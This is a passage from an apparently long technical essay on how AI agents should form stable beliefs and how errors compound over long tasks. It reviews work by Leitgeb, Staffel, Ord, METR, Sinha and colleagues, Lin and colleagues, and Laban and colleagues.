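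Still, a plan that needs all thirteen claims has a 49 percent chance of resting on a false one. Stability at one half keeps beliefs consistent but does not make them reliable enough for most work. Leitgeb's definition allows stricter thresholds. For a claim's probability to stay above *λ*, *m* must be more than *λ*/(1 − *λ*) times *o*. At *λ* = 0.9, *m* must be more than nine times *o*, so only two claims at 0.95 can be accepted together. Adding up their uncertainties gives the same limit.

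### What a stable belief survives

An agent on a long run learns many things one after another, so it matters that the guarantee still holds after each one. Learning something compatible with A rules out some possibilities and leaves the ratios among the probabilities of the rest unchanged. Each remaining possibility inside A is therefore still more probable than all those remaining outside A combined, so the same guarantee applies to the next observation.

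This holds only if the evidence rules out possibilities rather than just shifting the odds between them. In the earlier example of the out-of-date prices, the agent had a credence of 0.7 that the cache was the cause. If it considers only "the cache" and "something else", the cache passes the test, 0.7 against 0.3. Yet when the fix failed, the credence fell to 0.21, even though the failure ruled out neither possibility, since neither specified whether the fix would work.

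Dividing them further gives four:

| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| The cache is to blame and the fix works | 0.63 |
| Something else is to blame and the fix fails | 0.27 |
| The cache is to blame and the fix fails | 0.07 |
| Something else is to blame and the fix works | 0.03 |

The strongest stable claim is now that the cache is to blame and the fix will work, which has a probability of 0.63. If the fix fails, the agent has to revise that claim. A more cautious agent could adopt the next stable claim, that the fix will work if and only if the cache is to blame, which has a probability of 0.90. This agent would leave the cause open and treat the fix as a test. If the fix failed, it would conclude that something else was to blame, which would then have a probability of 0.79. The weaker claim seems the better premise for an agent in that position.

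When evidence contradicts a stable belief, the agent can fall back on weaker stable claims. If the evidence rules out both the login code and the database, the agent moves on to the network code, then to the display code. Flaminio and colleagues credit Delgrande and colleagues with a revision method that uses this ordering. The method agrees with probabilistic updating only in some cases, and the 2026 paper generalizes it to remove that limitation.

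The same paper also restates an earlier result about how much closure can force an agent to give up. Suppose an agent comes to believe a claim by raising its probability exactly to the Lockean threshold. The conjunction of that claim with anything it doesn't imply then has a probability below the threshold. So to keep its beliefs closed, the agent must drop every earlier belief that the new claim doesn't imply.

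### The Review paradox

Leitgeb also argues that people who reject closure run into trouble when they learn something new. His Review paradox continues the story of the preface. An author believes A and believes B, but does not believe "A and B". A reviewer then establishes that A is true.

The author updates by conditionalization, so A now has probability 1, and "A and B" is as probable as B. Leitgeb assumes that if two claims are equally probable, a rational person believes both or neither. He also assumes that learning something one already believes doesn't change one's beliefs. The author already believed A, so after the review she still believes B, and therefore "A and B" too. Since her beliefs haven't changed, she must also have believed "A and B" before the review, which contradicts the start of the story.

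To keep her original beliefs, the author has to reject one of the assumptions. The assumption about learning what one already believes looks weakest. Suppose A and B are independent, and the probability of each and the Lockean threshold are all 0.95. The probability of "A and B" is then 0.9025, but it reaches the threshold once she learns A. It seems right that confirming A should let her rely on more than before.

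*Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow, 2023) rejects the same assumption while keeping closure. In its example, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and you believe as much as a probability threshold of 0.99 allows. You first believe that heads will come within seven flips. If you leave and later hear that it did, you can reasonably conclude that it came within six.

The stability rule also conflicts with the assumption. If an agent believes "the login code or the database" and then confirms exactly that, the login code's probability rises from 0.45 to 0.5625. The login code now passes the test alone, so the agent acquires a new belief. Under the more permissive Humean thesis, the agent could raise its threshold and keep the weaker belief, but the theory doesn't require this.

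I would not give up probabilistic updating or accept closure because of this argument alone. But it exposes a problem for an agent that keeps a list of accepted claims without their credences. If A is already on the list, confirming A doesn't change the list, so the agent can't tell that it may now rely on "A and B".

Results in belief revision theory confirm that such a list is not enough. Under the standard theory, AGM (named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), a person who learns something compatible with her beliefs adds it, draws the consequences and keeps all her other beliefs. Kelly and Lin proved that, under plausible assumptions, no AGM method always agrees with Bayesian updating. *Probabilistic Stability* (Mierzewski 2018) showed that raising the stability threshold does not generally restore the agreement.

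In Mierzewski's 2025 paper, the agent instead updates its probabilities and applies the stability rule again each time. The paper describes exactly how the agent's beliefs then change and shows that a ranking of the possibilities by plausibility cannot reproduce those changes. An agent following the rule must therefore store something close to its actual probabilities. The 2018 thesis shows a use for rankings when an agent has lost its probabilities. If the agent replaces them with the least committal probabilities that fit its ranking, updating these and applying Leitgeb's rule gives the AGM result.

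### Irrelevant questions can destroy a stable belief

Whether a claim is stable depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. In *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, Staffel (2015) considers someone with these credences about two claims, p and q: 0.44 that both are true, 0.32 that only p is, 0.18 that only q is and 0.06 that neither is. She may believe p, because even the less probable of the two possibilities in which p is true has 0.32, which is more than the total probability that p is false, 0.24. If she also considers how an unrelated coin landed, each possibility splits in half. The least probable one in which p is true then has only 0.16, while the total probability that p is false is still 0.24. She may no longer believe p, though she has learned nothing about it.

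The effect is severe for an agent with many open questions. A belief with probability 0.95 remains stable when the agent also considers four unrelated coin flips, but not five. With five, each possibility in which the belief is true has a probability of 0.95/32, or about 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 probability that the belief is false. Staffel cites a general theorem by Gerhard Schurz that if the Lockean threshold is *t*, adding an independent question with at least *t*/(1 − *t*) answers always eliminates some of the original beliefs. For a threshold of 0.95, nineteen answers are enough. The agent that accepted thirteen claims together, with a joint probability of 0.513, can no longer do so once it considers a single coin flip.

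An ordinary form of reasoning by cases also fails in Staffel's example. The person could believe p if she learned that the coin had landed heads, or if she learned that it had landed tails, but she is not permitted to believe p before looking. Mierzewski shows that stable belief supports only very weak forms of reasoning by cases.

Leitgeb can answer that people don't consider every possible distinction, and that some ways of dividing a situation are more natural than others. An agent choosing which component to repair has no reason to divide the possibilities by the result of a coin flip. But the example of the out-of-date prices shows that dividing them too coarsely is dangerous, because the agent's belief about the cache looked stable only while it ignored how the fix might turn out. The agent needs to include every question whose answer could change its next steps, and it may not know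 partway through a run which questions those are.

### Lotteries and statistical evidence

Staffel also asks whether stability captures what we ordinarily mean by belief. Some people who say you shouldn't believe your lottery ticket will lose also say you shouldn't believe anything on purely statistical evidence. Suppose a bus hits your car at night. On their view, you shouldn't believe the bus was blue if all you know is that 90 percent of local buses are blue, but perhaps you may if a 90 percent reliable witness reports seeing a blue bus.

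The stability theory gives these answers when each ticket or bus counts as a separate, equally probable possibility, but not when the chances are uneven. Staffel imagines a lottery with six tickets whose chances of winning are 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. "One of the two likeliest tickets will win" is stable because even the less likely of the two has a 0.3 chance, which is more than the other four tickets' combined chance of 0.2. The person holding the ticket with a 0.11 chance may then believe that it will lose, which has a probability of 0.89. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, nobody may believe that her own ticket will lose, even though the probability is 0.999.

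Leitgeb could use stakes and attention to raise the threshold to 1 in all such cases. Staffel replies that stakes and attention would then determine whether the belief is permitted, regardless of its stability. She adds that stability can't be a minimum requirement either, because the coin example shows that it forbids beliefs that seem perfectly reasonable. She doubts that any theory based only on the pattern of a person's credences, and not on what the beliefs are about, could capture ordinary belief. *Pluralism about Belief States* (2015), another response to Leitgeb, questions the roles he assigns to beliefs and, as its title suggests, whether a single kind of belief state fills them all.

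This matters less for an agent than for a theory of belief, because the agent mainly needs to know whether a premise will hold, and a premise at 0.80 is equally likely to be true whether it comes from base rates or from a log. But the source of the evidence still makes a practical difference. Staffel explains that someone who relies on the odds of a lottery would have had the same evidence if her ticket were the winner. Similarly, an agent that clears a file because bugs are rare in such files would have had the same grounds if the file contained a bug. Reading the file would give it evidence that depends on whether a bug is there.

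### Is stability too skeptical?

Suppose an agent keeps retrying a request that fails half the time. The chance that one of the next seven attempts works is over 99 percent, but under the stability theory the agent isn't permitted to believe that one will. The chance that the first success comes on any particular attempt equals the chance that it comes on some later one, so no possibility is more likely than all those after it combined. After six failures, the belief would have only an even chance of being true. Goodman and Salow make this objection using a coin flipped until it lands heads. They add that, whatever the coin's bias, a stable believer can believe something uncertain about the number of flips only by believing that the first will land heads.

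In *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, Rott (2017) argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too skeptical for real life, and compares it with the tracking theory of Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly. In the tracking theory, an agent rules out a possibility when it is much less probable than the most probable one, and believes whatever follows from the remaining possibilities. If "much less probable" means at most a quarter as probable, the agent in the crash example rules out the display code (0.05 against 0.45) but not the network code (0.15). Unrelated coin flips don't change this, because they reduce all the probabilities in the same proportion.

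In *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, Douven and Rott tested how often each theory allows any belief that is less than certain. They drew up to ten million random probability distributions, with every distribution equally likely. At a threshold of 0.9, the proportions were as follows:

| Number of possibilities | Lockean thesis | Lin and Kelly | Leitgeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
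| 10 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

They proved that Leitgeb's figure has an approximate lower bound of (1 − *θ*)/*θ* at threshold *θ*, or about 0.11 here. At a threshold of one half, the figure is 1 however many possibilities there are. This offers limited reassurance, because a distribution counts as allowing a belief even if it rules out only the least probable possibility. Even at the higher thresholds they tested, more than nine in ten of the distributions that allowed a belief did so by ruling out just one possibility.

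The simulations probably overstate the problem for a working agent. An agent that has read the logs usually has a few leading explanations and a number of very unlikely ones, which makes stable beliefs easy to find. Random distributions seldom have this pattern. The fourteen independent claims and the repeated request are harder to dismiss, because agents often face both.

The tracking theory has the opposite fault. It compares possibilities only in pairs, so it can lead you to believe things that are almost certainly false. In an example from Goodman and Salow, a deck of cards is ordinary with probability 0.9, and otherwise it consists of 52 aces of spades. You are about to draw a card. Each possible draw from the ordinary deck has a probability of about 0.017, so the trick deck, at 0.1, is more than five times as probable as any of them. With a cutoff of five to one, you would believe that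 the deck is a trick deck, with a 90 percent chance of being wrong.

The same fault occurs with independent claims. If each claim has a probability of 0.95, the possibility that all are true is 19 times as probable as any possibility in which exactly one is false. An agent using the four-to-one cutoff would therefore accept a hundred such claims together, even though the probability that all of them are true is about 0.006.

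Goodman and Salow propose a third rule. The agent adds up the probabilities of the possible answers to its question, starting with the most probable, until the total reaches a threshold. It then believes that the truth is among the answers it included, along with any tied with the last one. This rule preserves closure and guarantees that everything the agent believes is highly probable. The next table applies all three rules to independent claims at 0.95, using thresholds of one half for stability and 0.9 for Goodman and Salow's rule, and the four-to-one cutoff for tracking.

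| Rule | Strongest belief about 14 claims | Strongest belief about 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Leitgeb | At least 2 are true (almost 1) | At least 1 is true (almost 1) |
| Lin and Kelly | All are true (0.49) | All are true (0.36) |
| Goodman and Salow | At least 12 are true (0.97) | At least 18 are true (0.92) |

"At least 18 are true" is by far the most useful of the beliefs about the twenty claims, but it isn't stable. If the agent checks two claims and finds both false, the belief's probability drops from 0.92 to 0.40, because the other eighteen must now all be true. An agent that uses this rule has to recalculate what it believes after every check. Its beliefs also depend on the question it asks. Before flipping a fair coin a hundred times, it can believe that there won't be more than ninety heads if it asks how many there will be. If it asks for the exact sequence instead, every answer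 is equally probable, so it can believe only what is certain.

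## Long tasks with the plan supplied: how errors feed later errors

The simplest model of a long run treats its steps as independent and equally likely to go wrong, just as most of the calculations so far treated an agent's claims as independent and equally probable. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and a single wrong step spoils the run, the agent completes *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. An agent with a 1 percent chance of error at each step has a 90 percent chance of completing 10 steps, a 37 percent chance of completing 100, and a less than 1 in 20,000 chance of completing 1,000.

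### The constant-error model

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used this formula to argue against language models in general. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In March 2023, at a debate at New York University, LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that if every token carries some risk of taking the answer permanently off course, a long enough answer is almost certain to fail.

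Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but questions its assumptions. At an error rate of 1 percent per token, half of all outputs would go wrong within about 70 tokens, and at 0.1 percent within about 700. Yet reasoning models write many thousands of tokens before reaching a correct proof or program. Either their error rate is tiny or one of the argument's assumptions is false. Miranda lists three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing can repair them.

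For agents, the assumption about repair looks the weakest, because a failed test or an error message often reveals a mistake. Miranda's alternative model has two states, on course and off course, with some chance of returning. Suppose an agent goes off course with probability 0.01 at each step and, once off, returns with probability 0.2 at each later step. After 100 steps it is on course with probability 0.95, compared with 0.37 if it can never return. Miranda proposes fitting both models to success rates on tasks of different lengths, but reports no results.

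### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the constant-error model to whole tasks, using results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and had estimated how long each takes a skilled person. It summarizes an agent by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the agent should complete half the time. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person fit the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two.

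In this model, the time horizon for 50 percent success is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The horizon for 80 percent success should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent, had an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People did better than the model predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate implies about 6 percent at twelve hours, but they completed more than 20 percent.

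Ord later gave up the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a new analysis that fits METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where *t* is the length of the task, *s* sets the scale, and *k* sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every agent, mostly about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

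The difference is large away from the middle of the curve. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, a constant rate implies a 6 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task, while a *k* of 0.6 implies 20 percent. But the longest task the agent can do with 99 percent reliability falls from about 1.7 minutes to 6 seconds. Ord adds that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 percent horizon about twenty times higher, so he regards the 99 percent horizon as deeply uncertain.

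*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a falling failure rate across tasks cannot show that an agent becomes safer the further it gets into a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the rest have one of 8 hours. Average success on one-hour tasks is 58 percent. If the failure rate were constant across the whole set, success on two-hour tasks would be 58 percent squared, or 34 percent, but the average is 45 percent. The failure rate is constant within every task but seems to fall because easy tasks account for a growing share of the successes. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

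METR's results suggest that an agent's success rate at a given task length combines tasks it reliably completes with tasks it reliably fails. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours always succeeds on about a third of the tasks near that length and always fails on another third. Its results vary from run to run only on the rest. METR runs each task six times, and if every run were a coin flip, the agent would succeed all six times on only one task in 64.

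Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent completes half of its two-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance of completing each task, two runs of the same task both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs succeed half of the time. Zhao used agreement between repeated runs to reanalyze METR's data. None of the main analyses clearly favored a falling failure rate. When Zhao compared runs from separate batches, the data favored a rising rate for all five leading models in METR's older release and for three of the five he could test in the newer release. He did not correct for testing many models at once.

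Even this result assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The 48-step chains began with the same steps as the 24-step chains. Over 100 chains with eight runs each, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

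Most of this drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. But gpt-oss-20b, a second model, also did worse when Zhao kept the lists the same and asked for more steps (with slightly different instructions). In another experiment, Qwen3-8B's failure rate on steps 19 to 24, counting only runs that had been correct up to then, was 1.8 percent in the short task and 13.4 percent in the long one. So a longer task can make a step harder before the agent has made any mistake. These were artificial calculations, and nobody has shown that METR's tasks behave the same way.

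The time-horizon results of 2026 weaken LeCun's conclusion more than they weaken the formula. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its tasks no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours. Sixteen hours is about sixteen times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, which under the constant-error model corresponds to an error rate about one-sixteenth as high. The formula makes long tasks hopeless only if *e* is fixed, and *e* has been falling fast. Ord's half-life remains a usable rule of thumb for tasks near an agent's 50 percent horizon, but it gives little information about how the risk changes during a run. Measuring that change requires an experiment that scores every step.

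### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests execution alone by giving models both the knowledge and the plan they need for a long task. Without these, an agent can fail because it lacks knowledge, chooses a bad plan, or carries out a good plan badly. Earlier researchers had found that reasoning models break down on longer versions of simple puzzles, and attributed this to faulty reasoning. Sinha and colleagues objected that the models had followed the correct plan for many steps before failing.

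The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57. The words it receives supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model never has to decide what to do next. In the main experiment it had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

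Each turn counts as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Suppose a model reports 60 when the total should be 57, then adds 5 and reports 65. Only the first turn counts as an error. A wrong total therefore does not lower later scores merely because the model builds on it. A separate measure, task accuracy, counts only runs with no mistake so far.

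Sinha and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The models did very well when they only had to look up numbers or add two numbers. They got slowly worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and worse still when they also had to look the numbers up. The hard part seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

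Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps, although the task needs no extra knowledge and most of the smaller models could already do a single step. Part of the reason is that small gains in accuracy per step compound over a long task. If accuracy per step is a constant *p*, the chance of success falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is about 69 steps at 0.99, 138 at 0.995 and 693 at 0.999. An improvement that barely shows on a test of single steps can therefore double the length of task a model can finish, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

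These models' accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, so the formula does not describe them exactly. One possible cause is the growing amount of text in the context window, and another is the accumulation of the models' own mistakes in it.

### Planting errors in the context

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with artificial ones in the same format. They made a chosen fraction of these answers wrong and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers are all correct, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the context. Any further drop at turn 100 as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the errors.

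With a perfect history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though the larger ones lost less accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) remained almost perfectly accurate, so greater size largely solved the problem with long contexts. But every model that answered directly, including those three, became less accurate as the planted error rate rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

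Planting the errors matters because ordinary runs cannot show whether past mistakes cause later ones. A model that has already made several mistakes may simply have a harder set of numbers, and it would then make more mistakes whatever its history contained. The experiment varies the history and keeps the task the same. It also shows that past errors do more damage than false premises would. When an agent accepts a wrong conclusion, the later steps that build on it are wrong too, but the scoring here excludes these carried-over errors, so the mistakes it counts are new ones the model makes in its addition.

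Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from how language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. Models learn new tasks from examples in the prompt similarly, and larger models are better at this. That would explain why using a larger model doesn't reduce the effect, though the experiment does not test this explanation directly.

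The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household chores in a simulation). They acknowledge that judging steps on these tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it.

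### Reasoning before answering

By contrast, Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which write out a long train of thought before each answer, were equally accurate at turn 100 whether every earlier answer was wrong or every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these reasoning models to get the task right rather than to continue the text plausibly. Alternatively, the models may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

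Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned with their earlier reasoning left in the context. An agent built on a reasoning model may therefore be less protected than the Qwen3 result suggests if its earlier reasoning stays in the context.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the largest number they could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not get beyond six. With it, the leading models of 2025 reached these lengths:

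| Model | Steps in one turn at 80 percent accuracy | Constant error rate this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A model could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel rather than in order, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test by having models multiply 2 × 2 matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. The models could not multiply even two matrices without reasoning, and they again did far better with it.

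Prompting models to check themselves by recalculating the whole history before each answer helped much less. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows, and their accuracy later collapsed more sharply than without the checks. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Removing old turns worked better. Gemma3 12B lasted longer the fewer recent turns it could see. It could do without the older turns because the next total depends only on the last total, the new word and the dictionary. A debugging agent may need something it read fifty steps ago, so it can't discard its history as freely. The shortened history also still includes the latest total, even if that total is wrong.

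Restarting a long task partway through may be safer if the agent starts from a correct intermediate result. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. He could not tell whether the shorter lists or the removal of earlier reasoning was responsible. To restart this way, someone or something must first verify the intermediate result.

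### Why accuracy per step does not settle the reliability of a run

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step doesn't always give the trajectory reliability, the chance that the whole run succeeds. This is true even if the agent is calibrated, so that it is right in 80 percent of the steps to which it assigns 80 percent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an agent that takes two steps, both of which succeed if a single toss of a fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step has a 0.5 probability of success, so an agent that always reports 0.5 is calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half of the time. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the agent is still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

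These two cases are the Fréchet bounds for two claims at 0.5. Between them, the answer depends on the correlation ρ between the steps. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two steps at 0.9 with a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855.

The chain rule is still exact for runs of any length. If λₜ is the probability that step *t* fails given that every earlier step succeeded, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is

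R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ).

A step's ordinary accuracy averages over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong. The chain rule needs its accuracy in clean runs only. Lin and colleagues derive the difference between the two. Let pₖ be the accuracy of step *k* over all runs, qₖ its accuracy in clean runs, Rₖ₋₁ the share of runs still clean before it, and ρₖ the correlation between succeeding at step *k* and having been clean until then. They prove that

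qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁).

The last factor grows as clean runs become rarer, so a weak correlation matters more as a run gets longer. For example, at a step with an overall accuracy of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.1, accuracy in clean runs is 0.957 if 90 percent of runs are still clean and 0.979 if only 36 percent are. In the second case, clean runs fail at this step less than half as often as runs overall.

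Both results assume that one failed step ruins the run, which isn't true of an agent that retries a failed command. If a step instead counted as successful only when the run could still succeed after it, multiplying the steps' success rates would work better. But nobody can observe that kind of success during the run, and judging it amounts to estimating the reliability of the whole run.

### Measuring the dependence on ALFWorld

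Lin and colleagues measured the correlation on ALFWorld, where an agent moves around a simulated house to do chores such as putting an object in the right place. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 games, with a limit of 50 steps. ALFWorld includes an expert planner that can work out the remaining steps from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it increased the number of steps remaining in the planner's solution.

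| Steps | Product of average step accuracies | Actual share of runs with no wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 |
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 |

The 20-step figures correspond to an error rate of about 3.5 percent per step across all runs and 2.3 percent in runs with no earlier errors. At 50 steps, error-free runs were about twice as common as the product of the per-step success rates predicts.

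Some of this clustering comes from differences in difficulty, since a hard game produces several errors and an easy one produces none. The agent attempted most games several times, so Lin and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each game. It was 0.035, compared with 0.079 when they pooled all the games, and its 95 percent interval only just excluded zero. The within-game correlation was higher under stricter definitions of a correct step. It was 0.178 when the game had to allow the action, and 0.395 when the action had to bring the agent closer to the goal.

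For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations were 0.267 and 0.265 under the two stricter definitions. There was no clear correlation under the lenient definition, which 96 percent of the model's steps met. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly secure for these two small models, but its size depends heavily on what counts as an error.

Errors were much less dependent on one another when questions shared only text. Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, which, unlike the steps of an ALFWorld run, did not use earlier results. The correlation between errors was close to zero in three of four conditions and 0.089 in the other, where the model answered mathematics problems in one shared context.

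### How clustering can raise success while errors breed errors

The ALFWorld result, that clean runs were more common than average accuracy predicts, is compatible with self-conditioning, in which each mistake makes the next more likely. Self-conditioning concerns how errors affect later steps, while the ALFWorld result concerns how often runs have no errors. An artificial example with three agents, each taking 20 steps, shows the difference. The first errs at 2 percent of its steps regardless of earlier errors. The second errs at 2 percent until its first mistake, then at 20 percent. The third errs independently at 5 percent, which is the second agent's average over all runs and steps.

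| Agent | Average error rate per step | Chance of no errors in 20 steps | Chance of at most one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2% | 2% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 2%, then 20% after a first error | 5% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Always 5% | 5% | 0.36 | 0.74 |

The self-conditioning agent makes as many errors on average as the agent that always errs at 5 percent, but they fall in only a third of its runs. More of its runs are therefore error-free, which is why multiplying average accuracies underestimates its chance of a clean run. That chance is the same as for the agent that always errs at 2 percent, because self-conditioning only begins after a mistake. On a task that tolerates one mistake, self-conditioning lowers the chance of success from 0.94 to 0.74.

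The example also shows why falling accuracy is weak evidence about what happens inside a run. The self-conditioning agent's average error rate rises from 2 percent at the first step to nearly 8 percent at the twentieth, even though the rate does not rise in runs that are still free of errors. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce a similar rise without self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues could rule out that explanation only because they had planted the errors.

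Real agents can sometimes undo a mistake but still fail the task. After its first wrong step on ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B got back to a point where the remaining route was as short as before the mistake in 60 percent of the affected runs, but it completed the task in only 10 percent of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 63 and 8 percent. Self-conditioning may partly explain the low completion rates, but the affected runs probably included more of the hard games, and every detour used up some of the 50 available steps.

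Predicting how an agent will do on a longer task therefore requires both its error rate in clean runs and its error rate after a mistake, and neither can be calculated from an average accuracy of 95 percent alone. The rate in clean runs gets harder to measure as runs lengthen, because fewer runs remain clean. If 2 percent of clean runs have their first error at each step, about 364 of 1,000 runs will still be clean after 50 steps and about 18 after 200.

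## Settling early on one reading of a request or of the evidence

The models that added up numbers were always given a clear task, but agents often have to work out what the task is. A user who asks for a script to remove duplicate customers may not have said what counts as a duplicate, so the agent must ask, keep the question open or guess. If it accepts a guess, every later step depends on that guess. The same problem can arise with evidence, when an agent forms a view from its first two search results and plans the rest of its searches around that view.

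### Splitting an instruction across a conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models do when a request arrives in pieces. They split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards", where the first shard gives the general aim and each later one adds a detail. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one message at a time. Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting, so the answer is 5 hours, but a model that answers before it is told about the melting will probably say 3.

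A second, cheaper model played the user. It revealed at most one shard per message and chose whichever fitted the conversation best, so a tested model that asked about a missing detail could get it. The tested models got no warning that details would be missing. Each conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal.

For comparison, the models also received each original instruction in one message, and all its shards in one message as a list. The list shows whether the rewording itself does any harm. It did little, since scores on the lists averaged 95 percent of scores on the originals. When the shards came one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39 percent across 15 models. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, scored as follows out of 100:

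| Task | Original instruction | Shards in one message | One shard per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The scoring favored the split conversations because a model could attempt an answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt (*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026).

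Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. For each instruction, they defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16 percent on average but raised unreliability by 112 percent. For GPT-4.1, the 90th percentile fell from 82 to 71 and the 10th from 68 to 24.

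This way of measuring aptitude understates the loss. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, and a model that solves such a task in only two runs out of ten still scores 100 for aptitude. The result shows that models can often get the right answer in a split conversation, but not that they usually do.

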